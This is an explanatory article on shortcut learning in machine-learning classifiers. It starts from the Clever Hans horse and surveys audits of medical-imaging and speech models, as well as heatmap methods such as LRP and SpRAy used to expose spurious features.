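# Right Answers for the Wrong Reasons in Machine Learning: Shortcut Learning and Clever Hans Predictors

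## What it means for a classifier to be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Sometimes it gives the right answer by relying on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the marker a hospital leaves in the corner of its X-rays. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of decision rule a shortcut. It scores well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. A model whose correct answers depend on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in 1904.

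### The horse

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent years teaching the horse. Hans tapped a hoof to answer questions, and appeared to add, handle fractions, read, spell and name the weekday of a date. Fraud seemed unlikely because von Osten never charged admission and Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of trickery. The psychologist Carl Stumpf opened a closer investigation that October and put his colleague Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments.

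In *Clever Hans* (1911; German original 1907), Pfungst reports experiments in which he varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse, Hans, could see the questioner. When Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals that nobody else present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, against 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the sums knowing the results. Hans also answered four of 14 calendar questions correctly, and his keeper, who was standing by, had known the weekdays for those four.

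Hans was then tested with blinders. He answered 2 of 35 questions (6%) correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials with them nobody could be sure whether Hans had looked round the edge. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which would wrongly suggest that Hans did not need to see anyone to answer.

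The cue was a tiny movement of the head. A questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which set Hans tapping, and jerked the head up a little when the count reached the right number, which stopped him. Questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the cue by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six such tests gave the same result.

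Pfungst also worked out how the habit had probably arisen. Von Osten set out wooden pins, spoke the number words, and gave Hans a piece of carrot for a correct count. The pins and words kept changing, but the jerk of the head came with every correct answer, so Hans learned to respond to the jerk. Von Osten sincerely believed he had taught Hans arithmetic. Hans's mistakes seemed to confirm this, because a jerk that came a moment too early or too late left him one tap out, which looked exactly like a miscount.

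### Training and testing a classifier

Developers train a classifier in much the same way. They collect examples paired with the right answers, called labels, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model, step by step, to reduce its errors on those examples. The labels specify the right answers but not how to reach them, and Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training examples perfectly.

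Developers evaluate a trained model on a test set, which is made up of examples held back from training. They usually create it by splitting one collection at random. This is a good way to detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help with new ones. But it doesn't detect shortcuts, because a random split leaves the same accidental regularities in both parts, and a rule that exploits them does as well on the test set as it did in training. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test sets often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, in which case average accuracy overstates how well the model will do elsewhere.

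Hans's public performances had this defect because the questioners usually knew the answers. Thousands of people watched and many asked questions, but more shows of the same kind would not have helped establish whether he was working out the answers or picking up cues from the questioners.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built their definition of a shortcut on this gap between kinds of test. They sort the decision rules that a model might end up with into four nested levels, each a subset of the one before:

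1. All possible rules, including useless ones.
2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these fail on new examples even from the same source, which is known as overfitting.
3. Rules that also pass a test set from the same source.
4. The intended solution, which keeps working on data that differ systematically from the training data.

A shortcut is a rule that reaches level 3 but not level 4. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, the training pictures show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules tell them apart: go by the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by the position. All three give the same answers on further pictures of this kind, so such pictures cannot show which rule a classifier uses. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network, a model built from layers of simple computing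 units, and it classified new pictures of this kind easily. When they put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had been going by position.

Position is a spurious feature here and shape is a core feature. Roughly, a core feature bears on the question, and a spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the data without bearing on it. Attempts to make this exact run into trouble. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a neat version. Write *y* for the right answer, *c* for the core part of the input and *s* for the rest. Then *s* is spurious if

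P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*) in training, and P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*) in deployment.

That is, *s* adds information about the answer beyond what *c* supplies during training, but adds none once the system is in use. This definition doesn't cover the stars and moons example. Shape completely determines the category there, so position adds no information even in training and doesn't count as spurious, yet the network used it. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) make a related objection to another formal definition, which excludes perfect correlations. They argue that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious. They use relevance to the task instead, which covers the toy example but requires someone to judge what is relevant. Researchers had still not agreed on a formal definition as of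 May 2026, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). The rough definition is adequate for most purposes.

### Two hospitals

Suppose hospital A sends 1,000 chest X-rays, 80% of which show pneumonia, and hospital B sends 1,000, 10% of which do. Each hospital's X-rays carry its own marker. A rule based only on the marker labels every X-ray from A "pneumonia" and every X-ray from B "no pneumonia". It is right for 800 X-rays from A and 900 from B, which is 1,700 of the 2,000, or 85%.

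The rule makes the same prediction for every patient at a given hospital. It sends 200 healthy people at A for treatment and misses all 100 sick people at B. Its overall score on a random test set from the same two hospitals is again about 85%, which does not reveal this pattern of errors. At a third hospital with a different marker, the rule has no basis for a prediction. It can fail even at the original two hospitals. If patients moved between A and B until both had the same share of pneumonia, with the total still at 900 cases, the rule would be right exactly half the time.

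A classifier that examines the lungs and is right 80% of the time at any hospital would get 1,600 cases right on the shared test set, while one that relies on the marker would get 1,700. A developer who picks the model with the best score would therefore wrongly pick the one that relies on the marker.

The marker does carry some information. A doctor who knows that most patients sent for an X-ray at A have pneumonia has good reason to take a faint shadow there more seriously. But the rule uses the hospital's average in place of evidence about the patient. Real classifiers have come close to doing this. Geirhos and colleagues cite one that could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and that did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not been trained on.

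### Unstable, irrelevant, forbidden

People may object to a feature like the marker for different reasons. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by a "spurious" correlation. In statistics the word means "not causal", but only 12 of the papers used it that way. Of the papers, 44% called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data, 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, 28% because it was harmful, and 18% because a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. The fact that a human would not use a feature is a weak objection by itself, since few people would object to a diagnostic system that beats doctors by detecting what they overlook. The other reasons amount to three faults, and a feature can have any one of them without the others.

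A feature is unstable if its link with the right answer holds in some places or periods and not in others. Every feature is unstable under some imaginable conditions, so calling one unstable only means something relative to where people will actually use the system. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which conditions they have in mind. The marker rule will keep scoring 85% if people use it only at A and B and the mix of patients there never changes. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which describes Clever Hans predictors as right for the "wrong" reason, therefore goes too far in saying that they are certain to fail in the real world.

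A feature is irrelevant if it does not bear on the question the classifier is meant to answer, however consistently it correlates with the right answer. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds and relies on the background of the photograph. Some correlations are accidents of data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The background is also a decent clue outside the dataset, because waterbirds are found on water more often, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the question, so if the classifier were meant to identify habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird's plumage would be irrelevant.

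A rule or a right can also forbid the use of a feature that predicts well. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, because women on average live longer and so draw more payments. Nobody in the case disputed the statistics, but the US Supreme Court held in 1978 that the practice was unlawful sex discrimination. Its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, explains that the statute protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. Similarly, an EU directive had let member states allow different insurance premiums for men and women where accurate actuarial data supported them. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that exemption in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), with effect from 21 December 2012.

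The hospital marker is both unstable and irrelevant, so it is a poor guide to the pension case. An external test, which uses data from a source that supplied none of the training data, can expose the marker. It would not reveal the problem with the pension charge, because women outlive men on average at the next employer too. Deleting the forbidden feature may not be enough either. Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men, and Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names would not have fixed it, since the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

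An illegitimate ground is a feature that should not count in a decision, even if it predicts well, because it is irrelevant or because a rule or right forbids its use. Instability alone does not make a ground illegitimate. A classifier that bases its decisions on the lungs may lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner, which is a reliability problem, but the lungs are still a legitimate ground.

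### Grounds and reasons

Take one of the 800 patients at hospital A who have pneumonia and whom the marker rule diagnoses correctly. The X-ray shows fluid in one lung, and that is what makes the diagnosis correct. It played no part in producing the diagnosis, which came from the marker. The fluid is a justifying reason: a consideration that makes a decision correct, whether or not it drove the decision. The marker is the operative ground, the feature that in fact drove this particular output. With Hans, the justifying reason for seven taps was that 3 plus 4 is 7, and the operative ground was somebody's head. (Whether a machine can have reasons in the sense in which a person does is a separate matter, on which philosophers disagree. Operative grounds only require that some features made a difference to the output and others did not.)

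By this measure, the marker rule gives 1,700 correct answers, none of them for a reason that justifies it. The 300 patients it gets wrong have an obvious complaint. It is less clear whether the patient at hospital A has one. She had pneumonia, the system's output was "pneumonia", and she got the right treatment and recovered. But if she asked why she was diagnosed, the true answer would be "because of where you were X-rayed". An accountability failure occurs when those responsible for a decision fail to answer for it properly, to the people it affects or to an overseer. The question is whether one occurred in her case, even though nothing went wrong.

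## Medical classifiers checked on other hospitals, devices and recordings

Real hospitals can differ as sharply as the fictional hospitals A and B. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team trained neural networks on one or two of these sources, then tested them on new X-rays from the same sources and on X-rays from the others.

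They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), as do most of the audits below. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, about the same as networks trained and tested at a single hospital (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data hardly improved its ability to tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital. The combined score was higher because it included comparisons between patients at different hospitals, where recognising Mount Sinai is usually enough to pick out the sick patient.

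Zech and colleagues ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Because this ranking only sorts patients into two groups, its AUC is the average of those two shares.

### What a drop at a new hospital means

The pooled network's AUC fell from 0.931 on its own sources to 0.815 in Indiana, so its internal score was inflated. It had the largest drop of the three networks but still performed best in Indiana, where the two networks each trained at a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756. These figures are rough because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases. A drop measures only how far the internal test overstated performance, so a developer who picked the network with the smallest drop could end up with a worse one.

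A drop in accuracy at another hospital doesn't prove that a network relied on a shortcut, because a network that examined only the lungs could also lose accuracy when the patients, equipment and labels differ. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels differed too, because the program that produced them counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

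To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
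| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

All five networks were tested on the same Indiana X-rays, so a difference in patients cannot explain why the gap between the last two columns varies. The gap is nearly zero when the hospital carries no information about pneumonia, and it grows as the hospital becomes more predictive in either direction. This pattern is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop.

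The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right can reveal the hospital, but removing them would probably not have helped. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray made only 14 mistakes on 30,450 images from NIH and Mount Sinai. On a sample of NIH images, roughly 36 of the 49 regions in each X-ray were individually enough to identify the hospital. Building a classifier for a single hospital would not necessarily prevent the problem either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones without error, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Their pneumonia rates also differed (41.1% for inpatients against 32.8% for emergency patients), so a classifier could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

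### COVID-19 and the worst possible dataset

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive X-rays from websites and figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones, all from NIH. They assembled a second dataset from a single region of Spain, expecting fewer accidental differences between its positive and negative images.

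DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The Spanish dataset was no real improvement, perhaps because its positive images came from several hospitals and its negative ones from a single hospital in an earlier period.

They also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The task itself might also have changed, because images chosen for publication tend to show visible disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

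They then swapped the text markers that indicate left and right between a negative patient's image and a positive patient's. The negative patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, and very few random patches of the same size had so large an effect. The positive patient's estimate fell but stayed above 98%, so the marker was not the only thing the network used. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top border, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the estimate, though it remained below 1%.

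DeGrave and colleagues argue that an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, because it causes no drop in accuracy. For example, a network can often recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at a new hospital. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new one. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They inferred this rather than measuring the share directly, but the logic is sound.

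### Changing the comparison instead of the hospital

Researchers can look for such shortcuts using images from a single hospital. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They used nearly all of the images to train and test a network, which detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, networks could also identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and, less reliably, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

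Badgeley and colleagues then matched the healthy patients in the test set to the fracture patients on more and more variables. With healthy patients picked at random, the network's AUC was 0.77. Matching each fracture patient to a healthy one by age and sex lowered it only to 0.76, but matching also by weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When they added hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

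This striking result comes from a fairly weak classifier. The team had shrunk each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, and the scanner was the largest source of variation in those summaries. Hairline cracks may have been lost in the process. The team applied the same test to a stronger network, which Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian emergency patients, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That network used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint and had about twice as many training images, with four times the fracture rate. Its test was also less demanding, because fewer variables had been recorded for matching its patients. Still, a classifier trained on hospital X-rays does not have to rely on the scanner.

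Badgeley and colleagues point out that a network's reliance on the patient's background can cause a problem even when it makes the network more accurate. A radiologist who knows that a patient is old and has just fallen will treat the network's output as further evidence from the image. If the network has already inferred age and urgency from the X-ray, the radiologist counts the same facts twice. The team simulated this by combining the network's output with the patient and hospital data as though they were independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on everything together and 0.87 for the patient and hospital data alone. The loss is small, but the radiologist cannot tell how much of the network's output is new information.

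Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, controlled the association between scanner and disease directly. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. The team had scans of 295 people, 153 with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. The scans came from two devices of the same model. One had broken sensors that left streaks, and the other had sensors that responded slightly too early. After the team corrected for these and other defects, a network could still tell the devices apart perfectly. Its AUC was 0.98 even when it was given only a 3 by 3 millimetre patch.

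That a network can identify the device does not mean that a disease classifier will use it. Bender and colleagues trained disease classifiers on subsets with different degrees of association, which they measured by the phi coefficient. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of sick and healthy people scanned on device 1, and *c* and *d* the same for device 2. Then

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

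If the two devices have equally many scans and half of all the people are sick, φ is the difference between the shares of sick people on each device. At φ = 0, the classifier did about equally well on both devices, although its early layers still contained plenty of information about which device had produced the scan. At φ = 0.25 (62.5% sick on one device and 37.5% on the other), its errors differed noticeably between the devices. At φ = 1, it based its predictions only on the device.

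An imbalance of 0.25 could easily arise by accident, for instance if a clinic recruits most of its patients before a new machine arrives and most of its healthy volunteers afterwards. The disease was also much harder to detect (AUC of about 0.77) than the device (1.00), which made the classifier more likely to rely on the shortcut than it would be in an easier task. The two devices were different versions of the same product, so two identical machines might be harder to distinguish.

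### Traces of what doctors have already done

Testing a classifier on data from other hospitals can reveal that it relies on the scanner, because scanners differ between hospitals. Medical practice varies much less, so a classifier that relies on something doctors do everywhere may pass every external test and still be useless or dangerous.

Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers had trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. A hospital that followed the model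 would have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had kept their death rate low. Asthma does affect the risk from pneumonia, so it is a core feature by any ordinary standard, but the model's low risk estimate reflected the effect of the treatment rather than the disease.

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier might learn to detect the drain, which is easier to see than the air, and might then miss patients who arrive in an emergency department without one. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this pattern when they divided the positive cases by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with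 a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid the classifier's weaker performance on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

Protserov, Repalo and colleagues described a similar problem in keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (October 2026). Their networks mark where in a video frame it is safe or dangerous to cut. Surgeons mostly hold their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so a network can use the instruments and lighting as a shortcut to find that zone. The training data came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but this variety did not prevent the problem because competent surgeons do the same thing in all of them.

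The team chose 23 short clips in which the instruments moved while the background stayed almost still, and compared the network's predictions on pairs of frames. A network that relied on anatomy would outline the same zones in both frames. The overlap, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical outlines), averaged 0.873 and was 0.668 in the worst clip. The team also brightened parts of the image artificially. When the extra light fell inside the predicted safe zone, on average 5% of the pixels that the network had classified as dangerous switched to safe.

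As a remedy, Protserov and colleagues pasted pictures of instruments at random positions into the training images. With two instruments per image, the average overlap rose to 0.908 and the overlap on the worst clip rose to 0.765. Pasting black silhouettes of instruments made almost no difference, so covering part of the picture does not explain the gain by itself. With random brightening during training, the share of pixels that switched from dangerous to safe fell to 1.5%, down from 5%.

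A network that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly consistent, so the team also checked accuracy on the ordinary test set. Accuracy hardly changed, which they had expected because the test images come from the same sort of surgeon as the training images. The repair should matter when a trainee puts an instrument in the wrong place, because the original network might extend the safe zone towards it. The team has not yet tested the networks on operations by inexperienced surgeons.

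### Diagnosis from silence

Researchers have also tried removing the evidence a classifier is supposed to need. In *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026), Jouaiti and Ma examined five collections of recordings that researchers use to detect illness from speech. An earlier group had classified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one well-known collection. Jouaiti and Ma cut the speech out of their recordings in the same way and trained classifiers on what was left. The scores below are weighted F1-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms. They come from one of the three sets of audio features the pair tried.

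| Collection | What the classifier had to detect | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier was instead asked to identify where each recording was made, which it could do better without the speech. In one analysis of TORGO, the most influential features were related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it.

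Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" the full recordings across all the collections. The table supports this for some of them, but in MDVR-KCL, taking out the speech removed most of the information, as expected if the classifier relied on the voice. With different features and some noise reduction, silence did better than speech there too (0.87 against 0.73), but they held back only about a fifth of the speakers for testing, roughly seven people in that collection and three in TORGO. The depression result is also weaker than it looks, because about 76% of the participants were not depressed, and a program that called everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. At 0.74, neither the speech nor the silence contributed much.

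### Race and sex

The features discussed so far have been irrelevant, or relevant in the wrong way. It is harder to decide whether a patient's race or sex counts as a shortcut, because either may reliably predict a disease, yet people may still object to using it.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays from outside sources, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists know of no sign of race on an X-ray. The team tested obvious explanations such as body mass and differences in disease rates, but none came close to accounting for the result. Leaving race out of the records is therefore not enough to keep it out of a classifier. But as with the photoacoustic devices, a network's ability to detect something does not prove that a diagnostic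 classifier uses it.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) found that disease classifiers whose internal representations contained more information about race, age or sex tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Methods for correcting these differences worked on new images from the same source, but often did not work on images from other hospitals. At those hospitals, the classifiers that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer. This association across many models supports the suspicion that classifiers use demographic information as a shortcut, but it does not establish that they did so for any particular patient.

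External tests are of limited use here, as in the pension case, because a difference between groups may hold at every hospital. Whether a classifier should rely on that difference may depend on its job. Doctors rightly consider age when they suspect a broken hip, but a program whose job is to report what the image shows of the bone should arguably leave age to the doctor, for the reason Badgeley and colleagues give. With race, a further worry is that a difference in the records may reflect who got diagnosed and treated, in which case the classifier passes on the effects of unequal care.

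### Designing the scanner out

Most of these teams found the shortcut after the data had been collected. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, set out in advance how they would prevent one. Their system diagnoses and grades prostate cancer from digital images of biopsy slides. The hospitals supplying the slides had selected their patients in different ways, so the severity of the cancers varied with the laboratory and the scanner. The protocol prescribes sampling the slides during training in a way that removes this association, as Bender and colleagues did at φ = 0.

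For testing, Mulliqi and colleagues distinguish partly external data, which come from a new laboratory but a familiar scanner, from fully external data, where both are new. They freeze the design before anyone runs the system on these slides. Some of the slides are scanned on several machines, including 287 that the team scanned on five. If the system grades the same tissue differently on two scanners, differences between patients cannot explain it.

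Pathologists often draw on the glass to indicate a cancer, so the team masked everything outside the tissue. Where ink lay on the tissue itself, they washed and rescanned the slides they had access to and excluded others. Pathologists also disagree about grades, so a drop in performance at a new hospital might only mean that its pathologists grade differently. To separate these explanations, one experienced pathologist regraded a sample of slides from most of the hospitals, and the team compared the system's grades with that pathologist's as well as with the local ones.

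This deals with most of the ambiguities in the pneumonia study. It cannot rule out a shortcut present in every laboratory, and the patients are mostly white, a limitation stated in the protocol. The protocol is a plan, so it contains no results.

### Systems in clinical use

Nearly all the classifiers in these audits were research models, and the auditors had often built them for the purpose. Badgeley and colleagues kept theirs simple so that they could train many of them, and DeGrave and colleagues deliberately copied a flawed way of collecting data. These audits show that shortcuts can arise, but it is much less clear how often they do in products that doctors use. Badgeley and colleagues cite a US Food and Drug Administration letter reporting that readers' AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 with the help of OsteoDetect, a commercial fracture detector, but better diagnosis does not show which features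 the program responded to.

In *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019) tested a skin-cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They used magnified images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. Doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, so ink probably appeared more often with melanomas than with harmless moles in the training images.

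The classifier also caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without the ink and all 23 with it, so the ink apparently turned one wrong answer into a right one. The product had this shortcut even though it had been approved.

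## Heatmaps and masking as evidence of what a classifier relied on

An external test produces one score for a whole group of patients, so it can't show which features led to a particular patient's diagnosis. Attribution methods are meant to show this by giving each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output. Researchers usually draw the scores for an image as a heatmap, with the highest-scoring pixels in the brightest colour. If a pneumonia classifier relied on the hospital's marker, the marker should be among the brightest parts of the heatmap.

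### From the output back to the pixels

Each unit in a neural network adds up the values it receives from the layer below, after multiplying each by a weight, and passes on a result. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works through the same layers in reverse. It starts with the output score, for instance the score for "horse", and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each of those shares in the same way, and continues down to the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the rule as

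R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (z<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>kj</sub>) R<sub>j</sub>.

Here R<sub>j</sub> is the share, or relevance, that unit *j* has received from the layer above, and z<sub>ij</sub> is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, typically unit *i*'s value times the weight between them. The sum over *k* covers every unit that fed into unit *j*.

Suppose an output score of 6 comes from two units, P and Q, which contributed 4 and 2. Pixel A supplied three quarters of P's input and pixel B the rest, so P's 4 is split into 3 for A and 1 for B. Pixel B also supplied a quarter of Q's input and pixel C the rest, so Q's 2 is split into 0.5 for B and 1.5 for C. The pixels end up with 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to the original 6. Contributions can also be negative, and different versions of the rule treat negative contributions differently, so the heatmap depends partly on which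 version the analyst chooses.

An older approach uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with LRP on a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. LRP assigned relevance to the ball and, later in training, to the tunnel the network had learned to dig through the wall. The gradient was strongest around the ball, where a ball would have changed the output most, and did not highlight the tunnel.

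### The horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics about small patches of the image. The two did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

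The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

The team then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier answered "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmap that prompted them, because they show that the tag changed the output. The edits only illustrate the effect on individual pictures, but the classifier's average heatmap for all horse pictures was also brightest along the bottom and in the bottom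 left corner.

### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and it only works if the inspector notices what is odd. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole category into groups. The analyst computes a heatmap for every picture, shrinks them all to the same small size and links each one to the few it most resembles. Let *W* be the table of these links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise, and let *D* be the diagonal table that lists how many links each heatmap has. The matrix

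*L* = *D* − *W*

has a useful property: the number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Groups in real data usually overlap a little, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. A person then examines the groups and decides what each has in common.

SpRAy found four ways the Fisher vector classifier recognised a horse. One group of heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

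SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, whose horse heatmaps had looked fine. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of other images by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network was using it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

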